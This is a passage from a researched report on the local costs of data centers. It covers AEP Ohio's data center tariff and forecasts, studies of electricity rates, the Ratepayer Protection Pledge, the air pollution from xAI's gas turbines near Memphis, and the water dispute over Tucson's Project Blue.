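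The manufacturers dispute that the forecast fell at all. Their association's president said AEP had never used the 30,000 figure for planning, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). AEP gave PJM a smaller figure of 11.1 gigawatts, which it calculated in a September 2025 presentation by multiplying the 13.0 gigawatts of study requests by 85 percent (AEP, 2025).

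The 85 percent in that calculation came from the tariff's minimum payment. The manufacturers told Utility Dive that AEP Ohio had used 60 percent under the old rules, which would have produced a forecast of 7.8 gigawatts from the same requests. The new tariff therefore raised the forecast by about 3.3 gigawatts with no additional data centers. The manufacturers are right that the amount of power a customer must pay for is a poor guide to how much it will use. But AEP expected this demand to begin only in 2031, so the higher forecast should not have raised the price in any capacity auction held so far. It could have influenced plans for transmission lines, which take longer to build.

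AEP Ohio responded that it was switching to a forecast based only on signed contracts. Those contracts totaled 17,861 megawatts in February 2026, including ones signed before the tariff. In March, PUCO's staff found some double-counting in AEP Ohio's expected growth, according to *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* (Kowalski, 2026).

### Costs the tariff doesn't cover

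Data centers had signed for 12,219 of those 17,861 megawatts, or 68 percent, before the tariff took effect, and the new terms don't apply to them unless they expand by 25 megawatts or more. They still owe a minimum payment under the older rules, which the manufacturers put at 60 percent and the law firm Vorys put at 65 percent in *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*. But most of the data center capacity AEP Ohio has agreed to serve carries weaker guarantees than the publicity about the tariff suggests. In April 2026 PUCO added another minimum monthly charge, again for new data center customers (WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026)).

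The tariff also applies only in AEP Ohio's territory. Meanwhile, the state subsidizes data centers with a tax break worth $140 million a year, as Goodnight (2026) points out in *Data Centers, Ohio's Electric Grid, and Your Power Bill*, a report for the advocacy group Innovation Ohio. The legislature voted to end the tax break, but the governor vetoed the repeal.

Even a fair division of costs won't help much if the utility builds lines it doesn't need. Maureen Willis, the state's consumer advocate, says nobody in Ohio independently checks whether smaller transmission projects are worth their cost, though together they can cost billions of dollars. Her office asked federal regulators in 2023 to require such a check, and Kowalski reported in September 2026 that it was still waiting for an answer.

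Ohio customers can choose their electricity supplier, and AEP Ohio buys electricity at auction for those who don't. A large data center that returned to this default service could have driven up the price for everyone on it. In August, PUCO (2026) also ordered data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning, and ordered AEP Ohio to then buy their electricity separately and charge them the full cost.

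PUCO can't do the same with capacity, because PJM runs that auction under federal rules. A PUCO spokesman said the costs of supporting data centers would "hopefully" fall only on data centers. The manufacturers criticized that word in *‘Hopefully’ Is Not Customer Protection*, and replied that a state tariff can't stop inflated forecasts from raising costs across the PJM region. Their description of the capacity gap is accurate, but they also have their own interests, since they pay for capacity too and worry that utilities will write the next special tariff for factories. They have appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court to overturn the data center tariff, and Willis filed a brief defending it in March 2026 (Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026)).

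Five data center companies gave $8.4 million in direct help with electric bills, enough to assist about 21,000 people (Shillcock, 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*). Spread over all of AEP Ohio's customers, that would be $5.60 each. By comparison, the rise in PJM's capacity price added about $333 a year to the wholesale cost of supplying the example household in the previous section.

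### Studies of retail rates

Economists at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that gets much of its funding from electric utilities, produced the estimate mentioned earlier that 10 percent more data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4 percent. Their paper, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, compared 48 states from 2015 to 2024.

Comparing states with many data centers to states with few could mislead, because developers may prefer places where they expect power to stay cheap. That would make data centers look as if they lowered prices. The economists therefore used a technique called instrumental variables, which requires an instrument, something that attracts data centers but has no other connection to electricity rates. They chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, because fiber-optic cables tend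 to follow the interstates and data centers need fiber. States with more highway also tend to have more people and larger economies, so the economists adjusted for both. They then predicted each state's data center capacity from its planned highway length and tested whether rates were lower where predicted capacity was higher.

Highway length is a fairly weak predictor. Its F-statistic, a measure of its strength, is 7.87, below the common rule of thumb of at least 10. The economists used a test that remains valid when the predictor is weak, and it still ruled out an average increase. The estimated decrease ranged from about 0.1 to 1.2 percent for each 10 percent of added capacity.

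That test doesn't help if highways affect electricity rates in some other way, such as through the industries that grew up beside them. Because the 1947 plan never changes, the method compares states with others in their region, not with their own past. Comparing each state with itself over time, without the instrument, gives an effect less than a tenth as large. Comparing changes from one year to the next shows no effect, which the economists take as a sign that savings arrive slowly. Using only data from 2019 to 2024 makes the instrument stronger, with an F of 21.6, but halves the estimated effect. The economists say data centers cut the average household's rate by 6 percent over those years, but the smaller estimate would imply a cut of less than 3 percent.

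The study is therefore stronger evidence that data centers didn't raise average rates much before 2025 than that they lowered rates by any particular amount. It also excludes households that buy electricity and delivery from separate companies, as many in Ohio do.

Other research on past rates points in a similar direction. In a study for the Virginia legislature's audit commission, the consultancy E3 found no sign that data centers had shifted costs onto households or small businesses. E3 has since reviewed 11 studies in a paper funded by the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, and summarized the paper in *Are Data Centers Driving Up Electricity Rates?* (2026). The summary notes that electricity demand grew most in states such as Texas and Virginia, where rates rose least, while rates rose most in California and New York, where demand fell. According to E3, Lawrence Berkeley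 National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds, reached similar conclusions for areas outside PJM. However, such comparisons don't establish how data centers affected rates. California's rates, for example, rose largely because of wildfires, which are unrelated to its number of data centers.

State averages can also hide local increases. A Georgia Tech study of counties finds such increases where utilities are small. The finding is plausible because a small utility has fewer customers to share the cost of a new substation.

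### Why past savings and present increases can both be real

EPRI's data end in 2024, before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. Until then, most of the grid had spare capacity. EPRI's example is the Northeast from 2014 to 2016, when wholesale power cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and households and businesses paid more than 10. A new customer on ordinary rates paid much more than the wholesale cost of its electricity, and the difference helped pay for existing wires and plants.

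When capacity runs short, a new customer also raises the price everyone else pays for it. Say a household spends $600 a year on delivery, and a new data center cuts that by a tenth, or $60. If the data center helps push up the capacity price, adding $150 to the household's bill, the household is $90 worse off. EPRI's economists acknowledge this effect in an appendix. The effect is smaller where a utility owns its power plants and charges customers what the plants cost to build and run.

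Even the paper funded by the data center industry attributes about half of PJM's price increase between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growth in demand. The market monitor's estimate is close, at 46 percent, but it measures the share of total capacity costs over four auctions that data centers caused.

EPRI's economists warn that their result could reverse. Gas turbines and transformers are in short supply, import tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and the federal government has stalled approvals for wind and solar projects. Utilities may also build for customers who never come if demand forecasts prove too high. The economists add that if the shortages are temporary, utilities can avoid price increases entirely by connecting data centers later or by charging them the inflated cost of expanding the grid. So by their account, much of any future increase would come from connecting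 data centers before supply catches up.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, President Trump announced that seven technology companies had promised to pay for the power their data centers need. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, the companies "guarantee" that this demand will not raise household electricity costs.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* lists five commitments. Companies will build, bring or buy enough power from new or additional plants to meet their new demand, and pay for all the upgrades needed to deliver it. They will pay for the plants and lines brought into service for them, whether or not they use the electricity. They will also hire and train local workers and, where possible, make their backup generators available in emergencies.

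The pledge has no penalties, deadlines or reporting requirements, and puts no one in charge of checking compliance. The companies agree only to "voluntarily negotiate" special rates with utilities and states. A commitment becomes enforceable when it is written into something binding, such as a tariff, a contract or a regulator's order.

In July, 23 governors signed an addendum promising to carry out the pledge "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." The addendum could matter more than the original announcement because states regulate the rates households pay. Ohio Governor Mike DeWine signed, and PUCO cited the pledge a few weeks later when it protected default customers from data centers' energy costs. But nine of the 13 PJM states' governors, including Virginia's, did not sign. The four who did were from Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia.

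Ohio's tariff already enforces part of the pledge. New data centers there have to pay whether or not they use the power, although one that uses none pays for at most 85 percent of its contracted capacity. The tariff is weaker than the pledge on the cost of delivering power. A data center that cancels has to repay the full cost of construction, but one that opens pays for regional transmission lines through its rates, as other customers do.

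Of the pledge's promises, only the one to add new power supply addresses capacity prices, and Ohio's tariff doesn't enforce it. A data center that pays its own capacity bill in full still raises the auction price for everyone else, which is why PJM's market monitor, as the previous section noted, doesn't think companies can keep the pledge under the current rules. To avoid the price increase in that section's example, the companies would have needed to add at least 5 megawatts of new capacity by the time their demand entered the auction.

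A company that finished its power plant before its data center could come close to keeping the promise. But the pledge doesn't require that order, and a company worried about its rivals has little reason to leave a finished data center idle while it waits for a turbine. If it takes power from the grid instead, other customers pay the higher price until the plant is ready.

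## Gas turbines at xAI's data centers near Memphis

A company that can't wait for grid power can also generate its own. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, has done this twice around Memphis, Tennessee, with portable gas turbines. This reduces some of the upward pressure on other customers' electricity bills, but it brings exhaust and noise close to people's homes. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI, though the lawsuits refer to it as xAI.

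### From Memphis to Mississippi

Memphis's chamber of commerce announced the first data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024, and xAI soon began installing turbines there. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a timeline from the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers are suing the company. In August 2024 the county health department had no permits on file for the site. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines. An aerial photograph in April showed 35, and after the mayor said only 15 were running, thermal images showed more than 30 in use.

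In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue xAI. The company removed the turbines it had no permit for, and in July the county approved the other 15. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, turning most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

xAI also wanted more power for its second data center, Colossus 2, than the grid could deliver on its schedule, as Gaffney reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but a subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On July 29, 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that portable turbines staying up to twelve months were "mobile sources" and needed no air permit. The first ones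 arrived three days later.

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists 69 turbines on the site by mid-July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Fourteen have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The other 55, which make up 87 percent of the capacity, mostly rely on water injection to cool the flame, and emit more than ten times as much nitrogen oxide per megawatt-hour as the 14 with SCR. They are supposed to supply power until xAI finishes a permanent plant of about 1,240 megawatts next to them. Mississippi approved that plant in March 2026 and required it to use SCR, but supply problems have delayed some of its turbines.

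### The legal position in late 2026

The NAACP sued in April 2026 under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private parties enforce it. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. xAI argued that the NAACP had no standing, that Mississippi had already classed the turbines as mobile, and that only the executive branch may enforce the law, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

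Judge Debra Brown ruled in October that the federal government could join the case but not end it by itself (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On October 30 she also refused xAI's request to dismiss, writing that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). She hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but she has rejected the interpretation that the state's exemption depends on.

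Mississippi and xAI signed an agreement in July stating that the turbines broke no state air permitting rules. The agreement bars new turbines and sets a retirement date for each existing one. After a September amendment, xAI must retire most of the turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions, between March and July 2027. It must retire the turbines with SCR by the end of 2026, so the turbines still allowed in January 2027 will be dirtier on average than those allowed in December.

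According to the Law Center, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in a January 2026 rule that even portable turbines need permits. But the same rule lets a new turbine that stays no more than two years emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million, while xAI's permanent plant is limited to 2.

### From exhaust to illness

Burning gas at high temperature produces nitrogen oxides. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways and can send people with breathing problems to the emergency room. Nitrogen oxides also help form ozone, which worsens asthma and bronchitis. Over several hours, some nitrogen oxides turn into nitrate particles small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. Doctors have linked such fine particles to heart attacks, strokes and early death. The costs include hospital bills, medicine, and pay lost by people who are sick or looking after a sick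 child.

### What satellites measured

The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitors with recent data are 25 and 28 kilometers from the turbines, so Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellite measurements of the total amount of the gas in the lower atmosphere. They compared the amount within 5 kilometers of the turbines with the amount over similar land 10 to 20 kilometers away, and checked how the difference had changed from the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025.

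From April to July 2026, the gap grew by about half of the site's earlier average, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly a quarter to three quarters. In a second satellite's data, this was the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. It grew as turbines arrived, and it extended downwind. Two other nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the turbines caused the increase. They are weaker evidence of how much of the gas people breathe, because the satellites measure it at all heights, not just near the ground.

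xAI told SuperTalk, a Mississippi broadcaster, that "current monitoring shows local air quality meets or exceeds EPA standards." For nitrogen dioxide, the official network has no monitor close enough to confirm that. For ozone, the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that readings in Memphis and in DeSoto County, where Southaven is, have exceeded the federal standard for several years, although DeSoto officially counts as meeting it. That problem is older than the turbines. A Mississippi official said of the permanent plant that nobody nearby would face unhealthy pollution, Particle News reported in *Mississippi regulators approve xAI's 41-turbine gas plant for Southaven data hubs*.

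### What models estimate

Researchers use models to estimate the illnesses a power plant causes, because counting cases nearby doesn't easily show which ones are due to the plant. They estimate how much the plant emits, where the wind carries it, and how much each person's risk rises. For Southaven, Qiang and colleagues estimate 4.4 early deaths a year from nitrate particles, which they value at $49 million in 2019 prices.

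Each step of the estimate could be inaccurate. Gas deliveries later in the summer imply emissions between 16 percent lower and 43 percent higher than the researchers assumed. A second atmospheric model gives 6 deaths, and redoing the main estimate with a newer study's link between particles and mortality gives 8.5. All these figures omit ozone, childhood asthma and particles emitted directly from the stacks, so the full harm is probably larger than $49 million.

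Estimates for other sites are similar in size. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, the biostatistician Michael Cork describes a study of on-site turbines at a data center in Loudoun County, Virginia. The study estimated that they would cause 3.4 to 6.5 deaths and $53 million to $99 million in damage a year, partly because so many people live nearby. The Nelson Institute's *Power at a Price* projects that two gas plants in Wisconsin would cause four deaths and $44.4 million in damage in their first year.

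Cork also estimated that xAI's permanent plant would cause $30 million to $44 million in harm a year, in work that the Southern Environmental Law Center paid for and described in *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). This estimate includes asthma, heart attacks and missed school days, which the $49 million figure for the temporary turbines leaves out, so the two figures don't show that the permanent plant will be nearly as harmful.

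### What waiting would have cost

Cleanview, an energy data firm, estimates that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to Gaffney. The emissions figures imply that the Southaven turbines generated about 590 megawatts on average from April to July 2026. At that level, each year of waiting for the grid would have cost xAI roughly $6 billion to $7 billion in revenue. The lost profit would have been smaller, since xAI would have saved on fuel and could have put off buying chips. xAI also uses Colossus 2 to train its chatbot, Grok, and training may bring in less money at first than selling computing time.

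Pollution controls would have been far cheaper. Based on figures in the satellite study, SCR for all the uncontrolled turbines would cost between $22 million and $29 million a year over a 30-year life and prevent about $43 million of damage a year. Even if xAI had discarded the equipment after one year, it would have cost very roughly $240 million, or about 4 percent of the estimated revenue.

The delay may have been a bigger obstacle to using SCR than the price. Six of the first seven SCR systems were ready by September 6, 2025, about five weeks after the first turbines arrived. Holding back the whole fleet for five weeks would have cost around $600 million in revenue. But better planning could have shortened the wait, because SCR can be fitted before a turbine enters service, which is also cheaper.

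How much of the harm comes from the hurry depends on what xAI would have done otherwise. The temporary turbines emit about five times as much nitrogen oxide as the permanent plant's turbines are allowed to. If xAI had waited for that plant, it would therefore have avoided at least four fifths of the $49 million in damage, or about $39 million a year. The benefit of waiting for grid power is less clear. Per megawatt-hour, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do 3.6 times as much damage as the grid's, but the total damage is about the same once sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, because some of the grid's extra power comes from coal. Waiting for the grid might have spared south Memphis the pollution without saving many lives overall.

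### Who lives nearby

About 116,000 people, including about 30,000 children, live where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Two thirds of the residents live in Tennessee, and 76 percent are Black. Twenty-seven percent live below the federal poverty line, compared with 18 percent in Shelby County, Tennessee, and 10 percent in DeSoto County, Mississippi, the surrounding counties.

Nitrate particles take hours to form, so half of the modelled deaths occur more than about 150 kilometers from the turbines. Mississippi, which allowed the turbines, has 18 percent of these deaths, Tennessee has 35 percent, and other states have 47 percent. The poorest neighborhoods are exposed to the most nitrogen dioxide and noise, but much of the risk of early death is spread thinly over people who live far from Southaven.

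It's hard to show that xAI chose the site because its neighbors were poor. The site previously held a power plant, is 1.5 kilometers from another gas plant, and is just over the state line from Colossus 2. Cheap land can't have mattered much to a company that, according to Mississippi's governor, is investing $20 billion in the state. Mississippi's looser rules may have mattered less than they seem to, because the Memphis health department had also just decided that temporary turbines could run without a permit.

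Hundreds of people attended the hearing on the permanent plant and nobody spoke in favor, but Mississippi approved it three weeks later. The opponents lacked influence over the decision, and those in Tennessee couldn't vote for the Mississippi officials who made it.

### Who pays

The $49 million works out to about $11 million per death, a figure economists derive from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of dying. Most of the total will never be billed to anyone, and the people who die early and their families bear nearly all of that loss.

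Medical bills are a smaller part of the cost, and taxpayers across the country share them through Medicare and Medicaid. Medicare, the federal program for older people, covers much of the hospital care for the 18,000 residents over 65. Medicaid, which the states and the federal government fund together, covers many poor children. Private insurers can recover their share by raising premiums. Workers without sick leave have no similar way to recover the pay they lose when they miss a day.

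Noise harms a much smaller group. xAI has put up a $7 million sound wall, but residents say they still can't sleep. Some have filed a proposed class action claiming that the plant has lowered their home values (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). The mayor of Southaven advised them to "consider selling" (CBS News, *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*). If the plant did lower home values, selling won't recover the loss. Gaffney interviewed a couple with children who don't believe they could afford to move, and whose mortgage is about $500 a month and main wage is $21 an hour.

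In return, the area gets some tax revenue and a few jobs. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that six data centers are expected to provide about 100 jobs in total, and that such projects come with large tax incentives, some lasting decades. Memphis has set aside 25 percent of its tax revenue from xAI for the neighborhoods closest to the company's sites. Any tax on the Southaven plant goes to Mississippi, where only a third of the most exposed residents live.

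### Permits, lawsuits and agreements

The Memphis permit requires SCR on the turbines it covers, and the threat of a lawsuit helped clear the others from that site. But within two months xAI was installing turbines a few miles south, and the wind carries their exhaust back into Memphis. *Policies for Reducing the Impacts of Power Sector Air Pollution*, a working paper from the research group Resources for the Future, finds a similar problem nationally. Rules aimed at protecting disadvantaged communities increased fine particles in some of them, while a national price on power plants' carbon dioxide prevented deaths in such communities at lower cost.

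The NAACP's suit could have more effect through an order to stop than through a fine. The maximum penalty is $124,426 per day of violation. If the court counted one violation a day, the maximum for a full year would be $45 million, or about three days of the estimated revenue. Almost all of the money would go to the US Treasury rather than to anyone living near the turbines.

xAI could have afforded to pay them directly. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the 116,000 people in the most exposed area would cost $116 million, about 2 percent of the estimated revenue. The city's 25 percent ordinance is the closest thing they have to such a deal, but the city council wrote it, and it doesn't limit pollution. A binding agreement would have needed someone with the power to refuse. Mississippi's regulator had that power and settled for retirement dates, with no payment to residents and no cap on total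 emissions.

A regulator that looks at one site at a time has little reason to demand SCR on a portable turbine. By the satellite study's estimates, SCR takes nine or ten years to prevent enough damage to cover its cost, and these turbines may stay for only one or two. If Mississippi counted only deaths within its borders, SCR would not be worth its cost even over 30 years. Yet the company that leases the turbines to xAI expects them to last 25 years, so they can pollute one site after another. A corrective tax equal to the damage would be about $26,000 per metric ton of nitrogen oxides. SCR costs about $14,000 per ton over its full life, so the owner would save money by installing it if the tax applied wherever the turbines went. An emission standard for portable turbines could also get SCR installed, and the White House began reviewing a proposed one in October 2026.

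## Water and the Project Blue data center in Tucson

Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and many data centers use water to remove it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to supply water to a proposed data center called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, is building it just outside the city anyway, with a cooling system that needs much less water but more electricity.

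### How data centers use water

Inside the building, air or sealed pipes of liquid carry heat away from the chips, which uses up almost no water. The heat must then be released outdoors. An evaporative system does this by evaporating some water to cool the rest, much as sweat cools skin, while a dry cooler blows outside air over the pipes. A data center can therefore advertise closed-loop cooling and still evaporate a lot of water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center that uses closed-loop liquid cooling for its servers but has reserved 8 million gallons of water a day to meet its needs in the hottest weather.

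Withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, well or pipe. Consumption is the part that doesn't come back, mostly because it evaporates. Data centers consume about 75 percent of what they withdraw, compared with about 12 percent for other customers of public water systems.

Nationally, data centers use modest amounts of water. Han and colleagues project that if data centers don't become more water-efficient, in 2030 these facilities will account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals from American public water systems and 4 to 7 percent of consumption. Peak demand is a bigger problem than total use, because a data center often needs six times as much water on its busiest day as on an average one, and the utility has to build enough pipes and treatment plants for the busiest day. Cooling 100 megawatts of computers by evaporation takes roughly 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of capacity.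 In the latest federal survey, from 2006, water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average spare capacity of 0.84 million gallons a day.

The local burden therefore varies widely. In *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) calculated that one data center's evaporative cooling would take between 0.2 and 134 percent of the local utility's peak capacity across ten American sites.

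Developers often pay for the expansion. In one Wisconsin town, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. But Indiana is helping to finance a project of more than $1 billion for an industrial district with a large data center, so taxpayers there are among the first to pay.

### Saving water with electricity

Many power plants also evaporate water, so a data center that uses more electricity consumes more water elsewhere. Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, modelled both effects for 200 megawatts of computers in Michigan. The table converts their results to acre-feet (about 326,000 gallons each).

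| Cooling | Electricity per year | Water consumed on site | Water consumed at power plants | Total water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 3.08 billion kWh | 5,230 acre-feet | 3,630 acre-feet | 8,860 acre-feet |
| Air | 4.06 billion kWh | 170 acre-feet | 4,790 acre-feet | 4,960 acre-feet |

For every 100 gallons of water the site saves, power plants consume an additional 23 gallons. Total water use falls by 44 percent, but electricity use rises by 32 percent.

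Most data centers would probably need less extra electricity than that, because the model used the least efficient version of each system. Han and colleagues compare two data centers that one company runs in Nevada. The one cooled mostly without evaporation used 6.4 to 10.2 percent more energy over the year for the same amount of computing. Technology companies report that evaporative cooling can cut electricity use by 25 to 35 percent, especially in summer, when the savings matter most to the grid.

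The location of the power plants also matters. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) weights each gallon by how scarce water is in the place that supplies it. On that measure, dry cooling can do more harm than good if the extra electricity it needs comes from plants in very dry areas.

### The plan Tucson refused

Project Blue's site is 290 acres of desert southeast of Tucson. In June 2025 the Pima County supervisors voted 3–2 to sell it for the project, according to AZPM's *Pima County approves $3.6 billion data center project near fairgrounds* (2025). The land was outside the city limits, so the plan depended on Tucson annexing it and supplying the water.

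The City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025) put the first phase's average water use at 440 acre-feet a year. Nearly all of it would eventually be reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater for uses other than drinking. Beale would spend $100 million on an 18-mile pipeline and a basin for returning water to the ground, then give both to the city's water utility. Beale would also pay for projects to replace all the water it consumed. The city had spare reclaimed water, since its customers were using 11,000 to 14,000 of the roughly 32,000 acre-feet available each year.

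The data center could open before the pipeline was ready, so the plan allowed it to use drinking water for up to two years. If the developer had been willing to wait for the pipeline, it would not have needed drinking water for cooling.

Project Blue's first phase would have used about as much water as one Tucson golf course or 1,760 houses, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue Community Meeting Presentation* (2025). With a later phase and a second site, the total could have reached 1,910 acre-feet, or about 1 percent of the water utility's supply.

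Farms use far more water than data centers. Phoenix New Times reported a projection that data centers in the Phoenix area would use 11,000 acre-feet a year and the power plants that supply them 44,500, compared with about 580,000 for agriculture. Statewide, all industry accounts for about 11 percent of water demand, and mines and power plants use three quarters of that, according to the Water Resources Research Center's *Rural Industrial Water Users* (2026). Researchers interviewed for Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026) did not blame data centers for this year's deep cuts in Arizona's Colorado River supply.

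Secrecy made it hard for residents to weigh any of this. A city spokesman told the Arizona Daily Star that he couldn't answer questions about the project's water use because of a non-disclosure agreement. The mayor told AZ Luminaria that she didn't know which company was behind the project, whose planned operator was Amazon Web Services. The city was still presenting the water figures at a public meeting on July 31, less than a week before the council voted unanimously to reject the project on August 6.

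### Wells instead of a pipeline

Beale then told the county that it would cool the buildings with air and a closed loop, the Arizona Daily Star reported. It committed to this in a new agreement with the county in December. Amazon withdrew after the change, leaving Beale looking for another customer, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

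Even an air-cooled data center needs some water, and Arizona law gives industrial users another way to get it if a city refuses to supply them. According to a draft report by the Kyl Center for Water Policy at Arizona State University, described by This Is Tucson, a company within three miles of a city's service area must first ask the city for water. If the city refuses and the company meets the other conditions, the state must let it pump groundwater for up to 50 years.

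Project Blue now has state permits to pump 96.5 acre-feet a year from two wells. Beale told the Arizona Daily Star that it expects to use only 17 to 22, mainly for kitchens, bathrooms and safety equipment. Filling the cooling pipes would take another 3 to 9 acre-feet, and manufacturers recommend replacing that water every five to ten years. State reviewers found no effect on neighboring wells.

In spring 2026 the city discovered that a construction contractor was trucking city water to the site to keep down dust, and cut off the supply. The county then cited the contractor for failing to control dust, and the contractor blamed the city's decision. A local recycling business supplied water for a while but stopped after a public backlash, according to *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026). If the contractor was right, cutting off the supply saved the city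 a little water but exposed people downwind to more dust.

The wells are now drilled, and Beale says the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The original plan was to open as early as 2027.

### The power agreement

The local utility, Tucson Electric Power, has agreed to supply the data center with up to 286 megawatts. State regulators approved the contract 4–1 in December 2025. It runs for ten years, sets minimum monthly bills, and requires the data center to pay for any new equipment that serves it alone, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC approves TEP energy supply agreement* (2025). It also includes a fee for leaving early. The commissioners in favor argued that the utility had to serve the data center regardless, and that without the contract the data center would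 have paid the standard rate for large customers, with fewer protections for everyone else.

Rachel Walden, who voted against the contract, wanted a longer term and stronger penalties for leaving. Her concern is reasonable if the utility has to build anything major for this customer, because a power plant usually takes more than ten years to pay off. Tucson Electric says in its *Data Center Campus Proposal* that it can manage with existing plants and solar and battery projects already under way. The state attorney general disagrees and expects other customers to pay for new generation. She has also gone to court over a clause that lets the utility and Beale set rates between themselves, according to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*.

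Most of this dispute would have arisen even if Tucson had supplied the water. In its fact sheet, the city expected the first phase to need 250 to 350 megawatts under the original plan, and the contract caps it at 286. Under that cap, air cooling mostly leaves less power for computing. The data center's operator therefore bears much of the extra cost, and electricity customers bear less of it than the phrase "trading water for power" suggests.

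### What the refusal changed

The refusal cut expected water use at the site by about 95 percent, from 440 acre-feet a year to around 20. Power plants will offset some of that saving, because they consume water to generate the extra electricity that air cooling needs. If the first phase draws 286 megawatts around the clock, or 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and air cooling adds as much electricity as in the Nevada comparison, the extra would be 150 to 230 million kilowatt-hours a year. Generating that with Michigan's mix of power plants would consume 180 to 270 acre-feet of water, or about half of the saving. Solar panels would consume less than 20 acre-feet. The actual figure for Tucson depends on which plants run more because of the data center, and nobody has published that.

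The city also lost the pipeline. Besides serving the data center, it would have let the city's Los Reales Sustainability Campus replace up to 306 acre-feet of drinking water a year with reclaimed water. Even if the data center had used drinking water at its full rate for two years, the switch could have saved the same amount in about three years. A city bulletin, *TL;DR*, suggested that the project could bring water improvements to the area nearly ten years sooner and save customers millions of dollars. Tucson can still build the pipeline, but its own customers would probably have to pay for it.

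So on drinking water alone, the city might have done better to accept. But the council also had to consider that the later phase and the second site would have used over three times as much water as the first phase, and that a promise to replace water would protect the city only as far as the city could enforce it. Refusing also cost the city tax revenue. A consultant had estimated that Tucson would receive $97 million over ten years, and it will probably get much less from a site outside its limits.

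In Coase's terms, Tucson had a right to withhold its water but no right to stop the data center. The city could have cooperated in exchange for a pipeline, but it refused. This removed most of the local demand for cooling water but had little effect on who pays for the electricity.

### Refusals elsewhere

In Uruguay, Google similarly changed its design for a data center that would have used 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day, about five times the average for Project Blue's first phase. It switched to air cooling during the country's worst drought in seven decades, after public opposition, as Akinade and colleagues describe. In Chile, an environmental court partially overturned Google's permit for a data center in 2024. A court with power over the permit can make a developer reconsider the whole project, whereas Tucson's council controlled only the water. The Netherlands and Ireland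 have imposed moratoriums on new data centers because of the centers' combined demand for water and energy.

In Arizona, ten city water providers had limited new large users by September 2025, according to the Morrison Institute. Tucson adopted an ordinance in August 2025, and a year later the council was considering changes that some residents thought too weak (Casanova 2026, *Tucson is set to approve changes for large water users*). These limits apply only to water the cities supply. In Buckeye, west of Phoenix, the state has stopped new housing developments that would rely on local groundwater, and existing ones must pay to replace what they pump. Circle of Blue reported that neither rule applies to data centers there.

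A developer turned away by a city therefore has good reason to try a rural area. Faivre and Cen warn of a similar effect from taxes on water or electricity, which could send companies to other jurisdictions. Several new proposals fit that pattern. One would put a data center on 160 acres outside Sahuarita, south of Tucson (Ferguson, 2026, *What is Project Gravel?*). After Project Blue, Pima County put time limits on new secrecy agreements with developers, but not on existing ones, including one that had kept a proposal near Sahuarita out of public view. SpaceX, which owns xAI, wants to build a $50 billion campus in rural Cochise County, east of Tucson. That project faces questions about water and power before a hearing on December 9 (Migoya, 2026, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*).

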